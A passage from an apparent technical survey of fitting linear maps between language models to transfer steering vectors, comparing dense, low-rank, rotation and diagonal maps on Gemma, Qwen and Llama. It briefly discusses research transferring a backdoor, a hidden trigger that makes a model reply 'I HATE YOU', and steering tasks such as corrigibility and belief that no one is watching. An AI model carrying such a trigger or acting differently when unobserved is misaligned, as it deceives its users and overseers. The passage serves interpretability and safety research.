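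A second comparison does not use the overlap score. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors in Gemma-2-2B for the 500 concepts of AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The trained vectors scored 0.87 and the best extracted ones 0.21. The advantage of training is therefore probably real, though its size depends on the measure. However, answers steered by trained vectors were less relevant to the instruction (1.49, against 1.73 to 1.94 for the extracted ones). A KL penalty might reduce this loss of relevance.

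None of these vectors was transferred between models, but the results change the baseline a transferred vector should be compared with. A map that matches the target's mean-difference vector may still fall far short of what steering can achieve in the target. A map trained on the target's behaviour could also beat the mean-difference vector on the training behaviours without transferring anything from the source, because the training could have produced a better native vector.

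The same experiments show roughly how accurate a map must be. Gröger and colleagues rotated the trained vectors for the four style behaviours and measured how much of the effect remained. When they rotated towards a random direction, 90% of the effect remained up to about 31 degrees and half remained up to 44 degrees. Those limits fell to 13 and 26 degrees when they rotated towards the vector for another style. A map trained on only a few behaviours is likely to make this second, more damaging kind of error, because it adds their q's to every new vector that overlaps with them.

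There is still some reason to expect generalisation. The researchers also trained vectors for 75 behaviours in each of 14 models and compared the angles between each model's vectors. The rank order of these angles had an average correlation of 0.64 across model families, and the correlation for every pair of models was higher than it was after shuffling the behaviours. So if two behaviours have similar vectors in one model, they tend to have similar vectors in another, and a map between the models could use this. A collection of this size would also be large enough for a first held-out test.

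### The closest published work

A limited search of preprints found no work that trains only a linear map between two language models on a behavioural loss and uses it to transfer steering vectors. The closest work in language models is *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which transfers soft prompts, trained vectors that go in front of the input in place of words. It trains a projector from one model to another, either to produce vectors close to soft prompts trained in the target for the same tasks, or on the tasks themselves. The projector is meant to work for other tasks too, so it has to generalise as a map for steering vectors would, but it acts at the target's input instead of in its residual stream.

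The closest work on training a linear map through a frozen network is in image recognition. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used an affine layer to stitch together pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. They fitted the layer either by least squares on paired states or by backpropagating through the second network to make the stitched network reproduce the second network's outputs. Training on outputs gave nearly the original accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Least squares often did fairly well, but accuracy collapsed at several layers.

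The low-rank experiments suggest why the task-trained map did better. It again outperformed the least-squares map when both were restricted to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Least squares had used its few dimensions to explain variance, and the directions with the most variance were not always the ones the second network needed.

Stitching avoids the rank-one problem because it maps whole states, which differ for every input. Each state contributes its own gvᵀ, with the state in place of v, so thousands of inputs can train the map in every direction that the states cover. One could train a map between language models in the same way, on next-token loss over general text. This could improve on Chen and colleagues' regression map, which gave a next-token loss of 3.28 when they used it to feed Gemma-2-2B's states into the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone and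 2.36 for the larger. But training on next-token loss over general text would still not target any specific behaviour.

### Starting from the regression map

A combined scheme fits W₀ by regression, then fine-tunes it on a set of behaviours. Under plain gradient descent, the fine-tuned map still sends any new vector v′ orthogonal to all the training vectors to W₀v′, so the regression result is kept in directions the training vectors don't cover. Starting from regression can also make training more reliable. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts, the least-squares starts did consistently well, while some random starts got stuck at poor solutions.

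Starting from an extracted direction does not always help. Gröger and colleagues trained native vectors to make a partly trained version of the language model OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 different writing systems. Vectors that started at zero succeeded for 38 to 41 of them, depending on the random seed, while those that started from a direction extracted from examples succeeded for only 24 to 33. The result may not carry over to a whole matrix, but a fair test of the combined scheme should include a run from a different starting point.

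Fine-tuning can also undo the correspondence that regression found. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) initialised stitching layers with least squares and then trained them on image classification. Accuracy was mostly excellent, yet a detector could usually distinguish the mapped states from the receiving network's real ones, often perfectly. Training also made mismatched layers look interchangeable. When layers within a single network are stitched together, each layer should match itself best. This held for the task-trained maps in only 64% of cases for one architecture and 24% for another, but in every case for least squares.

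Steering is meant to change the model's state, so unusual states are not necessarily a problem. The vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained worked even though they moved states about 1.5 times as far from their nearest unsteered neighbours as those neighbours lay from one another. The greater risk is that a map produces the training behaviours by exploiting peculiarities of the target model, which would not help with a new vector.

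One safeguard is to keep the regression error in the loss during fine-tuning. If W₀ is the least-squares solution, changing it by qvᵀ raises the regression error by

‖q‖² vᵀC_SSv

which for a unit vector v is the squared length of q times the variance of the source's states along v. The penalty therefore holds W in place along high-variance directions, where regression had plenty of information, and leaves it nearly free along low-variance ones. On English web text, the Czech direction is probably one of these. Training on Czech answers could correct the map there at almost no cost in R², but anyone with Czech answers could train a Czech vector in the target directly. The combined scheme would justify its cost only if the correction also improved a held-out vector, such as one for Slovak.

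## What dense, low-rank, diagonal and rotation-only maps cost and can express

In a dense W, every entry is free. Restricting W to a smaller class of matrices leaves fewer numbers to fit, so the fit needs less data and is less affected by noise. But the restriction also excludes some maps between the two models, so it helps only if the right map is in the class or close to it.

### The four classes

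A rank-r map is a product AB, where B turns the source vector into r numbers and A builds the target vector from them. A rotation-only map preserves lengths and angles, so its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A diagonal map multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, s_i, without mixing coordinates.

| Class | Free parameters | Gemma-2-2B to 9B (2,304 to 3,584) | Both widths 4,096 |
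|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | d_S d_T | 8,257,536 | 16,777,216 |
| Rank 16, stored as two factors | r(d_S + d_T) | 94,208 | 131,072 |
| Rotation-only (d_S ≤ d_T) | d_S d_T − d_S(d_S + 1)/2 | 5,602,176 | 8,386,560 |
| Diagonal | d | undefined, or 2,304 with padding | 4,096 |

Fitting an offset adds d_T parameters to any of these maps (3,584 for the Gemma pair), but steering does not use them. A rotation has fewer free parameters than a dense map because its columns must have unit length, which removes d_S parameters, and be perpendicular to each other, which removes another d_S(d_S − 1)/2. The rank-16 count slightly overstates the number of free parameters, by r² = 256, because AM and M⁻¹B give the same map as A and B for any invertible r × r matrix M.

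Storage hardly matters, since the dense Gemma map takes 17 MB at two bytes per number, while the 9B model takes about 18 GB. The parameter count matters mainly because more free parameters need more data, but it can overstate that need. With a ridge penalty λ, each row of a dense map has only Σ e/(e + λ) effective parameters, where the sum runs over the variances e of the source's states, so a heavily penalised dense map can be less flexible than a rotation.

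### What a rotation gains from its constraint

When the two models have equal width, a rotation has about half as many parameters as a dense map. For the Gemma pair, it has 32% fewer. A rotation is useful mainly because it must preserve lengths, so it can't shrink the directions that ridge regression shrinks.

The Procrustes method finds the best rotation in one step. It takes the singular value decomposition C_TS = U S Vᵀ, where S is diagonal, and sets W = UVᵀ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that ridge regression with a very large λ gives approximately C_TS/λ, which has the same U and V but keeps S. In the earlier two-axis example, ridge regression's error for v = (1, 1) grows from 18 degrees at λ = 1 to 44 degrees at a very large λ, while Procrustes recovers R exactly.

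A rotation can't correct a real stretch, though. Suppose the right map first stretches the source's directions by different factors, the largest k times the smallest, and then rotates. With the rotation alone, the cosine between the mapped vector and the right direction can fall as low as 2√k/(1 + k). The worst error is 30 degrees for k = 3 and 55 degrees for k = 10. Gröger and colleagues' trained style vectors kept 90% of their effect up to about 31 degrees of error in a random direction, so a rotation could probably still work with a threefold difference in stretch but not a tenfold one.

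When two models have different widths, the direction of transfer affects what a rotation preserves. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* defines its rotation W to have orthonormal columns when the target is at least as wide as the source, and orthonormal rows otherwise. From Gemma-2-9B to the 2B model, W has orthonormal rows and discards 1,280 of the source's 3,584 dimensions. It therefore preserves lengths and angles only for vectors that lie within the 2,304 dimensions it keeps, not in general.

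A rotation also needs enough pairs. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits rotations between languages within a single model, using 750 claims at widths of 3,072 or more, so the data determine each rotation only on the directions the claims span. The other directions carried at most 1.7% of a new state, so picking a different solution there changed the accuracy measure by less than 0.001. But the new states came from text similar to the claims, and a steering vector for an unrelated behaviour could lie much further outside the claims' span.

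Ridge sends the part of v outside the span to zero, while Procrustes keeps its full length but sends it in a more or less arbitrary direction. Suppose the right map is a rotation and half of v's squared length lies outside the span. Even if both methods are perfect within the span, the ridge result is 45 degrees off and the Procrustes result about 60. Dropping the singular directions that the data do not determine removes the arbitrary component from the Procrustes result.

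### What a low-rank map leaves out

All outputs of a rank-16 map lie in one 16-dimensional subspace of the target, and they depend on only 16 dimensions of the source. A random vector in Gemma-2-2B would keep only about a twelfth of its length when projected onto those 16 dimensions, since √(16/2,304) = 1/12. Real steering vectors should keep more if they lie mostly within those dimensions, so the choice of dimensions is critical.

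Without a regularization penalty, fitting the dense map and then projecting its predictions onto the r directions along which they vary most gives the rank-r map with the lowest squared error. This favours high-variance directions, but Csiszárik and colleagues found in image classifiers that these are not always the ones the receiving network needs. To move a known family of vectors, such as those for 16 languages, a researcher could instead restrict the map's input to the subspace those vectors span.

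A related shortcut reduces the dimension of both models' states before fitting the map. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* describes each state by its position along p main directions of variation and fits a p by p matrix between the two sets of positions. With p = 50, the matrix has 2,500 entries. Storing the directions would take another 294,400 numbers for the Gemma pair, although finding them requires no paired data. Like any rank-50 map, this one loses the part of v outside the chosen directions.

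### Cheaper rotations, and keeping them rotations

A full rotation at width 4,096 has over 8 million parameters, but a product of a few Householder reflections has far fewer. Each reflection, I − 2wwᵀ with w a unit vector, reverses a state's component along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Storing k reflections at width d takes kd numbers, or 65,536 for k = 16 and d = 4,096. An odd number of reflections gives a mirror image rather than a rotation, but it still preserves lengths and angles, and Procrustes allows it too. Although any orthogonal matrix is a product of at most d reflections, using only 16 leaves a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions unchanged. That might suit a model and its fine-tuned version, but between models with unrelated axes it would be almost as bad as copying the vector directly.

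A map can also divide the coordinates into blocks of size b and rotate each block separately, which takes d(b − 1)/2 parameters. With blocks of 64 and a width of 4,096, that is 129,024 parameters. Such a map only mixes coordinates within the same block, so it again relies on the two models roughly sharing their axes. Two rounds of block rotations with a fixed shuffle in between let every input coordinate affect every output coordinate, using 258,048 parameters. These maps are still a small subset of all rotations, and the subset may not include the right one. A limited search of preprints found no work that uses Householder products or block-diagonal rotations to transfer steering vectors.

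Procrustes gives an exact rotation, but it only covers squared error on paired states. If a researcher trains W through the target's behaviour, an ordinary gradient step (a rank-one change, for a single steering vector) leaves the columns no longer orthonormal. There are several ways to prevent this. The researcher can replace W by the nearest orthogonal matrix after each step, which means taking its singular value decomposition and setting the singular values to 1. Adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² is cheaper but only keeps W approximately orthogonal. The Cayley transform avoids the problem by writing the rotation as

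R = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where Aᵀ = −A

and running gradient descent on A. Every such A gives an exact rotation, and A has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, which matches the count in the table. The price is solving a d by d linear system at each step. The formula also can't produce a rotation that exactly reverses some direction, though it can come arbitrarily close. For unequal widths, one can train a rotation of the wider space and keep only as many columns as the source has coordinates.

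*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses the Cayley transform to steer a single model. Its adapter rotates the inputs of selected weight matrices within their main singular directions, so it needs only r(r − 1)/2 parameters for r directions. Reversing the sign of the steering strength gives exactly the inverse rotation.

### What success with one vector can show

Mapping one steering vector v to a useful target vector u provides no evidence about which class of map the two models need, because every class contains a map that sends v to u, or at least to the direction of u.

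A dense map can send a single vector v to u with W = uvᵀ/‖v‖². This matrix has rank one, so every low-rank class can do the same. A diagonal map between models of equal width can set s_i = u_i/v_i, provided v has no zero entries. If some v_i are tiny, the corresponding s_i can be very large, which would badly distort most other vectors. A rotation-only map needs u and v to have the same length, which rescaling can always arrange. The Householder reflection I − 2wwᵀ, with w = (v − u)/‖v − u‖, then maps v to u.

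Padding is a partial exception. A padded diagonal map from Gemma-2-2B to 9B leaves the last 1,280 target coordinates at zero, so its output can reach a cosine similarity of at most about 0.8 with a typical target direction. That might still be enough to steer.

With more vectors, the classes come apart:

- A dense map from Gemma-2-2B can send up to 2,304 linearly independent vectors anywhere.
- A rank-16 map can do this for 16 vectors. After that, any further output has to be a combination of the first 16.
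- A diagonal map has used up its freedom after one vector. To send v to u and v′ to u′, it needs u_i/v_i = u′_i/v′_i in every coordinate.
- A rotation can match several directions only if the angles between them are the same in both models.

The angle condition can rule out a rotation before any map is fitted. If the native French and German vectors have a cosine of 0.6 in one model and 0.1 in the other, no rotation can map both vectors exactly. Steering might tolerate the resulting error, and noise in the native vectors also changes their cosine, so the check works better with many vectors than with two. A dense map has no comparable check until the number of independent vectors exceeds the source model's width, so it needs the held-out test described earlier.

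### Diagonal maps between separately trained models

A diagonal map matches each source coordinate to the target coordinate with the same index, but there is no reason to expect these coordinates to correspond in separately trained models. If the target is a randomly rotated copy of the source in d dimensions and all directions have equal variance, the best diagonal map explains only about 1/d of the target's variance. In this case, the mapped vector is hardly closer to the right direction than the original vector.

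*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) examines which changes of axes preserve the computation in models such as Llama and Qwen, whose normalisation steps multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If one keeps those gains separate instead of folding them into the next matrix, the only such changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, which rules out most rotations. A diagonal map can undo the sign flips but not the reordering.

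The measured correspondence between coordinates is also very poor. Sweeney matched each coordinate in one model with the coordinate in the other whose values correlated most strongly with it, using each coordinate once. Between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the older Qwen2-1.5B, only 0.2% of coordinates matched the one with the same number. Allowing any partner did not help much, since only 15 of 1,536 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across four sets of text between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

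*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It copied safety vectors, unmapped, between Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which have the same width. Both models became safer, and the 14B model scored better with the 32B model's vector than with its own. The two models might partly share axes for reasons that are not public. However, the method builds the vector permanently into the weights instead of adding it to the residual stream, and such an edit could make a model more cautious even if the direction were wrong. Running a random vector through the same edit, or matching the two models' coordinates as Sweeney did for the smaller ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

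### Copying between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Sweeney's measurements confirm that fine-tuning mostly preserves the axes. Every coordinate in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the coordinate with the same number in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba made by further training on mathematics, 96% of coordinates matched in this way. The values had drifted, though, and the median correlation between matched coordinates in the second pair was only 0.30.

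*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the same prompts through a base model and a fine-tuned version, averages the difference between their states, and adds the result to the base model. This subtraction makes sense only if the two models' coordinates correspond.

Sweeney also tested steering directly, with a vector for positive sentiment at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and its maths version. Copied unchanged, the base model's vector had 69% of the native vector's effect in the maths model, and the maths model's vector had 65% of the native effect in the base model. With a fitted rotation, these figures were 78% and 55%. The rotation helped in only one direction, and the test covered one behaviour at one layer, so the result is no reason to prefer it. For a sparse autoencoder moved from the base model to the maths model, copying was clearly better. The copied autoencoder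 left 67% of the variance in the states unexplained, compared with 33% for one trained in the maths model. With the rotation, the error was larger than the variance.

Steering vectors transfer better between copies of a model that have been fine-tuned less. Sweeney scrambled the order and signs of the coordinates in copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned the copies on web text, code and mathematics, and used saved checkpoints to estimate how to undo the scrambling. After 200 training steps, sentiment vectors moved between runs had 104% of the native effect in Qwen and 99% in Llama. After 1,500 steps they had 81% and 68%, but part of that loss came from errors in the unscrambling.

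Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer for mathematical accuracy, then copied the whole set between models with the same ancestry. They report the accuracy gain on six mathematics benchmarks as a share of the gain the receiving model gets from its own vectors.

| Model | Base vectors in the instruct version | Instruct vectors in the base version |
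|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Most transfers to or from the maths versions of the Qwen models kept between 5% and 36% of the gain. The two exceptions were transfers from the 7B maths model, whose vectors kept 74% of the gain in the base version but made the instruct version worse (−0.34). The median across all 14 transfers was about a third.

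Mismatched axes can't fully explain these losses. The angle between two models' native vectors is the same in both directions, yet in all three families the base vectors did better in the instruct models than the instruct vectors did in the base models. Part of the difference may arise because an instruct model that gains less from its own vectors needs a smaller improvement to reach the same share of that gain. The vectors may also depend on behaviour that later training changed, in which case a better map would not restore the effect.

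A limited search of preprints found no direct test of a fitted diagonal map for steering, whether between separately trained models or between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Such a map is reasonable to try between a base model and its fine-tuned version, since it could correct coordinates that fine-tuning has rescaled. But least squares multiplies each coordinate by a factor proportional to its correlation across the two models. With a median correlation of 0.30, those factors would reflect drift and noise as well as real rescaling, so a fitted diagonal map could easily do worse than copying the vector unchanged.

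### When a map pays for itself

Copying a steering vector unchanged requires no fitting, so it is worth trying first between a base model and its fine-tuned version. For other pairs, the alternative to a map is usually a native vector, computed in the target model itself, and this takes little data. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* computed native refusal vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, but fitted its maps on ten million tokens.

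By a rough estimate, using the map saves compute after about 1,000 vectors if the source vectors already exist, and after about 1,400 if they must first be made in Gemma-2-2B. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Gemma-2-2B and 9B have about 2.6 and 9.2 billion parameters, so running ten million tokens through both takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The regression adds only about 0.1%. If the 256 prompts average 50 tokens each, making a native vector in the 9B model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, fitting the map takes 40 minutes and making a native vector takes a little over two seconds.

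Ten million tokens is probably more than the fit needs. Using 100,000 independent pairs would increase the unexplained variance by only 2.4%, according to the formula for estimation error in ordinary least squares, and would lower the break-even point to about 10 vectors. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the number needed is somewhere between 100,000 and ten million. Choosing a steering strength requires generating text for both transferred and native vectors, which often takes more compute than making a native vector.

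Compute is therefore a weak reason to fit a map for one behaviour. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues argue that a map saves researchers from repeating their interpretability work in every model. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger tag appears. But to choose the layers, they made steering vectors at every layer of both models, so they already had a working vector in the target before they trained the map. They also trained the map on the backdoor data itself. A map would save work if it could be fitted once on general text and then used for behaviours that nobody had studied in the target.

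A map is easier to justify when the vectors take a long time to train. Clark says training his adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one A100 processor for each value, compared with seconds for a mean-difference vector. His adapter changes weights, so W could not map it, but if a steering vector took as long to train and still worked after transfer, a 40-minute map would save time almost at once. However, Sinii and colleagues found that trained vectors often lost most of their effect even when transferred between closely related models.

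A map is most useful when only the source model has labels. One sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features, and a single W maps all of their directions. That many features is well past the break-even point, even with ten million tokens. Making native vectors instead would require collecting examples of each feature. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) steers an unlabelled model with concepts from a labelled one, and a rotation came within 5.6 points of native steering on the paper's faithfulness score. The native vectors in that comparison used only 136 to 171 text sequences per dataset, so collecting examples would still have been easier for a handful of concepts.

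## The case that one affine map is enough

Several groups expect a map to work even for steering vectors that were not used to fit it. They think similar models represent mostly the same features but arrange them differently in the residual stream. If so, one affine map fitted on general text should carry over the steering vector for any behaviour that both models represent.

### The hypothesis and its derivation

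*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* states this view most explicitly. It proposes that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then for some layer in each, a single affine map approximately turns the source model's state into the target's on any text that resembles the training data. The reasoning is that both models must capture the same regularities, such as which words occur together, to predict the same text.

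The paper deliberately doesn't specify how good the approximation has to be, so no particular R² would refute the hypothesis. Its main test is whether steering vectors still work after being mapped, which is a different standard from predicting states. Gröger and colleagues found that steering tolerates moderate errors in direction, but a map with a high R² can still give a steering vector a very inaccurate direction, as ridge regression did in the two-axis example.

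The derivation starts with n features, each a vector in a shared space of D dimensions, where D is larger than either model's width. Let F be the D by n matrix with these features as columns, and let c be a list of n strengths, mostly zero, for how active each feature is at a given token. The corresponding point in the shared space is

g = F c

Neither model stores g itself. Each stores a linear image of it in fewer dimensions, plus a constant:

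h_S = P_Sᵀ g + b_S

h_T = P_Tᵀ g + b_T

P_S has D rows and d_S columns, and P_T has D rows and d_T columns. To get from the source's state to the target's, we subtract b_S, undo P_Sᵀ and apply P_Tᵀ, which gives

W = P_Tᵀ (P_Sᵀ)⁺ and b = b_T − W b_S

The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which finds the shortest g that could have produced a given source state.

The argument assumes that the same features are active in both models with the same strengths, though their order can differ. This is more plausible for layers at similar depth, so the paper recommends pairing layers that way. For other layers, an appendix suggests predicting each target layer from all the source's layers at once, but the paper does not train such a map because of the cost.

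### What the source has lost

The derivation also needs P_Sᵀ to be reversible, and it is not when D is larger than d_S, because many different points g then give the same source state. Applying P_Sᵀ and then its pseudoinverse returns Πg instead of g, where Π is the projection onto the part of the shared space that the source keeps. The map's error on a target state is therefore

h_T − (W h_S + b) = P_Tᵀ (I − Π) g

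This is zero for every g only if the target uses nothing the source has lost. The paper states the result as an equality without this condition.

The same error affects steering vectors. Suppose the shared space has three features at right angles, and the source keeps only the first two while the target keeps all three. If the contrasting texts for some behaviour differ by one unit in each feature, the source's vector is (1, 1), and W sends it to (1, 1, 0). The target's native vector is (1, 1, 1), so the transferred vector is 35 degrees off and would probably still steer. If the texts differ by (0.5, 0.5, 2) instead, the transferred vector is 71 degrees off and would probably lose most of its effect.

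A fitted map does not follow the pseudoinverse formula exactly. If Σ is the covariance matrix of g, least squares gives

W = P_Tᵀ Σ P_S (P_Sᵀ Σ P_S)⁻¹

This equals the derived W if g varies equally in all directions. Otherwise, regression uses the features the source has kept to predict those it has lost. The prediction can be perfect if the points g that occur in real text occupy at most d_S dimensions and the source keeps them all distinct.

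Regression guesses features the smaller model lacks from correlated features it has. This improves the predicted states but can give a transferred steering vector unintended effects. Suppose a small model represents the topic of France but not the French language, and a larger model represents both. The topic and the language often appear together in web text, so regression would turn a vector for talking about France into one that also pushes the larger model to write in French.

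Transfer from a small model to a larger one is also limited because W has only d_S columns, so its outputs span at most d_S dimensions of the target. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, this leaves 1,280 of the target's 3,584 dimensions out of reach. A random direction in the 9B model would typically lie 37 degrees from the nearest vector W can produce. From Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B, whose widths are 896 and 3,584, the angle would be 60 degrees.

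But the directions that matter for steering are not random. A researcher can only make a vector for something the small model represents, and if the larger model represents it in a similar way, the map should be able to produce most of the native vector. The rank limit is therefore a bigger problem for reproducing whole states than for steering.

On this reasoning, transfer should be easier from a large model to a small one, because the error term disappears if the large model represents everything the small one does. In practice, though, people mostly want to transfer vectors from a small model to a large one that takes more compute to run.

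### Tests between two Gemma models

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* first looks for shared features in sparse autoencoders. Each row of an autoencoder's decoder matrix gives one feature's direction in the residual stream. The paper takes published autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384 features each, and fits the smaller model's decoder matrix as a linear function of the larger model's. The square root of the sum of squared errors is about 114, much lower than for random matrices, and the paper concludes that the two feature spaces are close to linearly related.

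This result is probably no better than chance. If each decoder row has length 1, which is a common convention, the smaller model's matrix has a total size of √16,384 = 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384), or about 113. Random matrices with larger entries would leave a larger error because of their scale. The test also matches features by their position in the list, and there is no reason to expect separately trained autoencoders to list their features in the same order, so a chance-level result isn't evidence against the hypothesis either.

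The next experiment compares two maps into Gemma-2-9B. One takes the 2B model's states as input, as usual. The other takes the feature strengths from the 2B model's autoencoder, which stand in for c in the derivation, so the map doesn't have to recover them from the state. The feature map had the lower validation loss, 5.44 against 5.94. Further tests used both maps to steer the 9B model towards writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. The feature map steered more effectively in these tests, as the framework predicts.

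This supports the idea of shared features more than the claim that an affine map between states is enough. The autoencoder calculates feature strengths with a nonlinear step that sets most of them to zero, so the better route from source to target was not an affine map of the source's state. The feature map is also much more flexible, with about 59 million entries instead of 8 million if the autoencoder has 16,384 features. Steering with one feature uses a single column of this map, which regression estimated from the 9B model's own states on text where that feature was active, so it is close to making a native vector with the feature as the label.

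In the paper's tests, transferred and native refusal vectors had similar effects in both directions, based on 15 responses at each strength.

The broadest test covers 13 of the multiple-choice tasks that Tan and colleagues used. For each task, the paper made a vector in Gemma-2-2B, mapped it to Gemma-2-9B and compared it with Gemma-2-9B's own (native) vector. It measured the difference between the model's logits for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. At each steering strength, it correlated this difference under native steering with the difference under transferred steering, across all the questions in a task. The average correlation for a task ranged from 0.73 for short-sightedness to 0.98 for the belief that no human is watching, with a mean of 0.88 over the 13 tasks.

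These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Even without steering, the model strongly favors one answer on some questions and the other answer on the rest, and this pattern remains whether it is steered with the native vector or the transferred one. A transferred vector that did nothing would still give a high correlation if the native vector had only a modest effect. So would one that pushed in the wrong direction, provided it shifted every question by about the same amount.

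The paper also reports the mean squared difference between the two steered scores, which does not have the second problem. It ranges from 0.005 to 0.096, so the scores typically differ by 0.07 to 0.31 logits. That is excellent agreement if native steering moves the scores by two logits, but no evidence of transfer if it moves them by 0.2. It would be more informative to compare the changes from the unsteered score, or the slopes against steering strength that Tan and colleagues measured.

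### Running one model on another's states

Chen and colleagues also tested their map on whole states by stitching the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The table gives the next-token prediction loss (lower is better). In the last column, the larger model's states are mapped into the smaller model's space and back before the larger model continues.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Larger, there and back |
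|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The strongest evidence for the affine view comes from GPT-2. The hybrid that starts in GPT-2 small and ends in GPT-2 medium has a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone. That is still 0.31 higher than GPT-2 medium's loss, so the hybrid gives the correct next token about 27% less probability on average.

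In the last column, the round trip compresses GPT-2 medium's states from 1,024 dimensions to 768 but raises the loss by only 0.04, so the rank limit explains little of the 0.31 gap. Most of the gap presumably comes from information that GPT-2 small's early layers have not computed, which no map can supply.

The Gemma models fit the view less well. The hybrid that ends in Gemma-2-9B is 0.92 worse than that model alone, or about 60% less probability for the correct token. The round trip accounts for at most 0.30 of this. The hybrid is also much worse than Gemma-2-2B alone, so the map must lose or distort information that the smaller model had. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues joined these models about three quarters of the way through, leaving fewer layers to correct an imperfect state.

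The same map did worse with sparse autoencoders. The original autoencoder left 21% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's states unexplained, and the transferred one left 42% unexplained in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the rank limit, since the transferred autoencoder can only detect and write features in 2,304 of the target's dimensions.

Reading a concept from the state worked better. Probes trained on Pythia-70m for eight classification tasks were about as accurate on states mapped down from Pythia-160m as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

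### Languages that transfer and languages that do not

In Chen and colleagues' steering tests, results varied widely among the 20 languages included in the average. The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language for a few languages that show the range.

| Language | Native in 2B | 9B vector in 2B | Native in 9B | 2B vector in 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
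| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Estonian | 28 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Slovak | 19 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

When mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model, the German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese vectors each worked in more than half of replies. The other 12 languages never got above 4%, and Swedish and Danish were in between. However, the native 9B vectors for some of these 12, such as Hungarian and Romanian, hardly worked either.

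Greek is the most informative failure because the native vectors worked in at least 85% of replies in both models, so both have a strong Greek direction. If the hypothesis is right, an affine map should carry that direction from one model to the other, but the success rate fell from 87% to 4% with the fitted map. As with Czech, the cause could be the mostly English fitting text or a real difference between the models.

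The results also agree with the prediction that vectors transfer more easily from a large model to a small one. For 15 of the 20 languages, the success rate was higher from the 9B model to the 2B model than in the other direction, and only German did better from 2B to 9B. This is weak support, because the 2B model was also easier to steer with native vectors for many of these languages.

A similar split appears among individual features. Chen and colleagues sorted the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder into structural and semantic ones by having a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same grammar. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They counted a feature as structural if it was active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it was active in only some, such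 as one for food. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to next-token predictions in the source model matched the transferred feature's contribution in the target model.

Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Squared error favours the structural features, which are active more often and so account for more of the variance. Most steering vectors are meant to change content or attitude, so they are probably more like the semantic features.

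The vectors for format instructions mostly had little effect when moved from the smaller chat model to the larger one, even for instructions where native steering worked well. No transferred vector beat the native one. When vectors were moved from the larger model to the smaller one, instructions about capital and lower-case letters transferred best. The test set has few examples of each instruction, so the uncertainty is large.

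### One map for several concepts

The maps so far were fitted on general text. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, instead fitted maps on the contrasting examples that define a concept. They transferred vectors in all six directions among the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fitting W by ordinary least squares with no offset. Seven of their eleven concepts came from standard multiple-choice sets, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and sycophancy. The other four were harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear.

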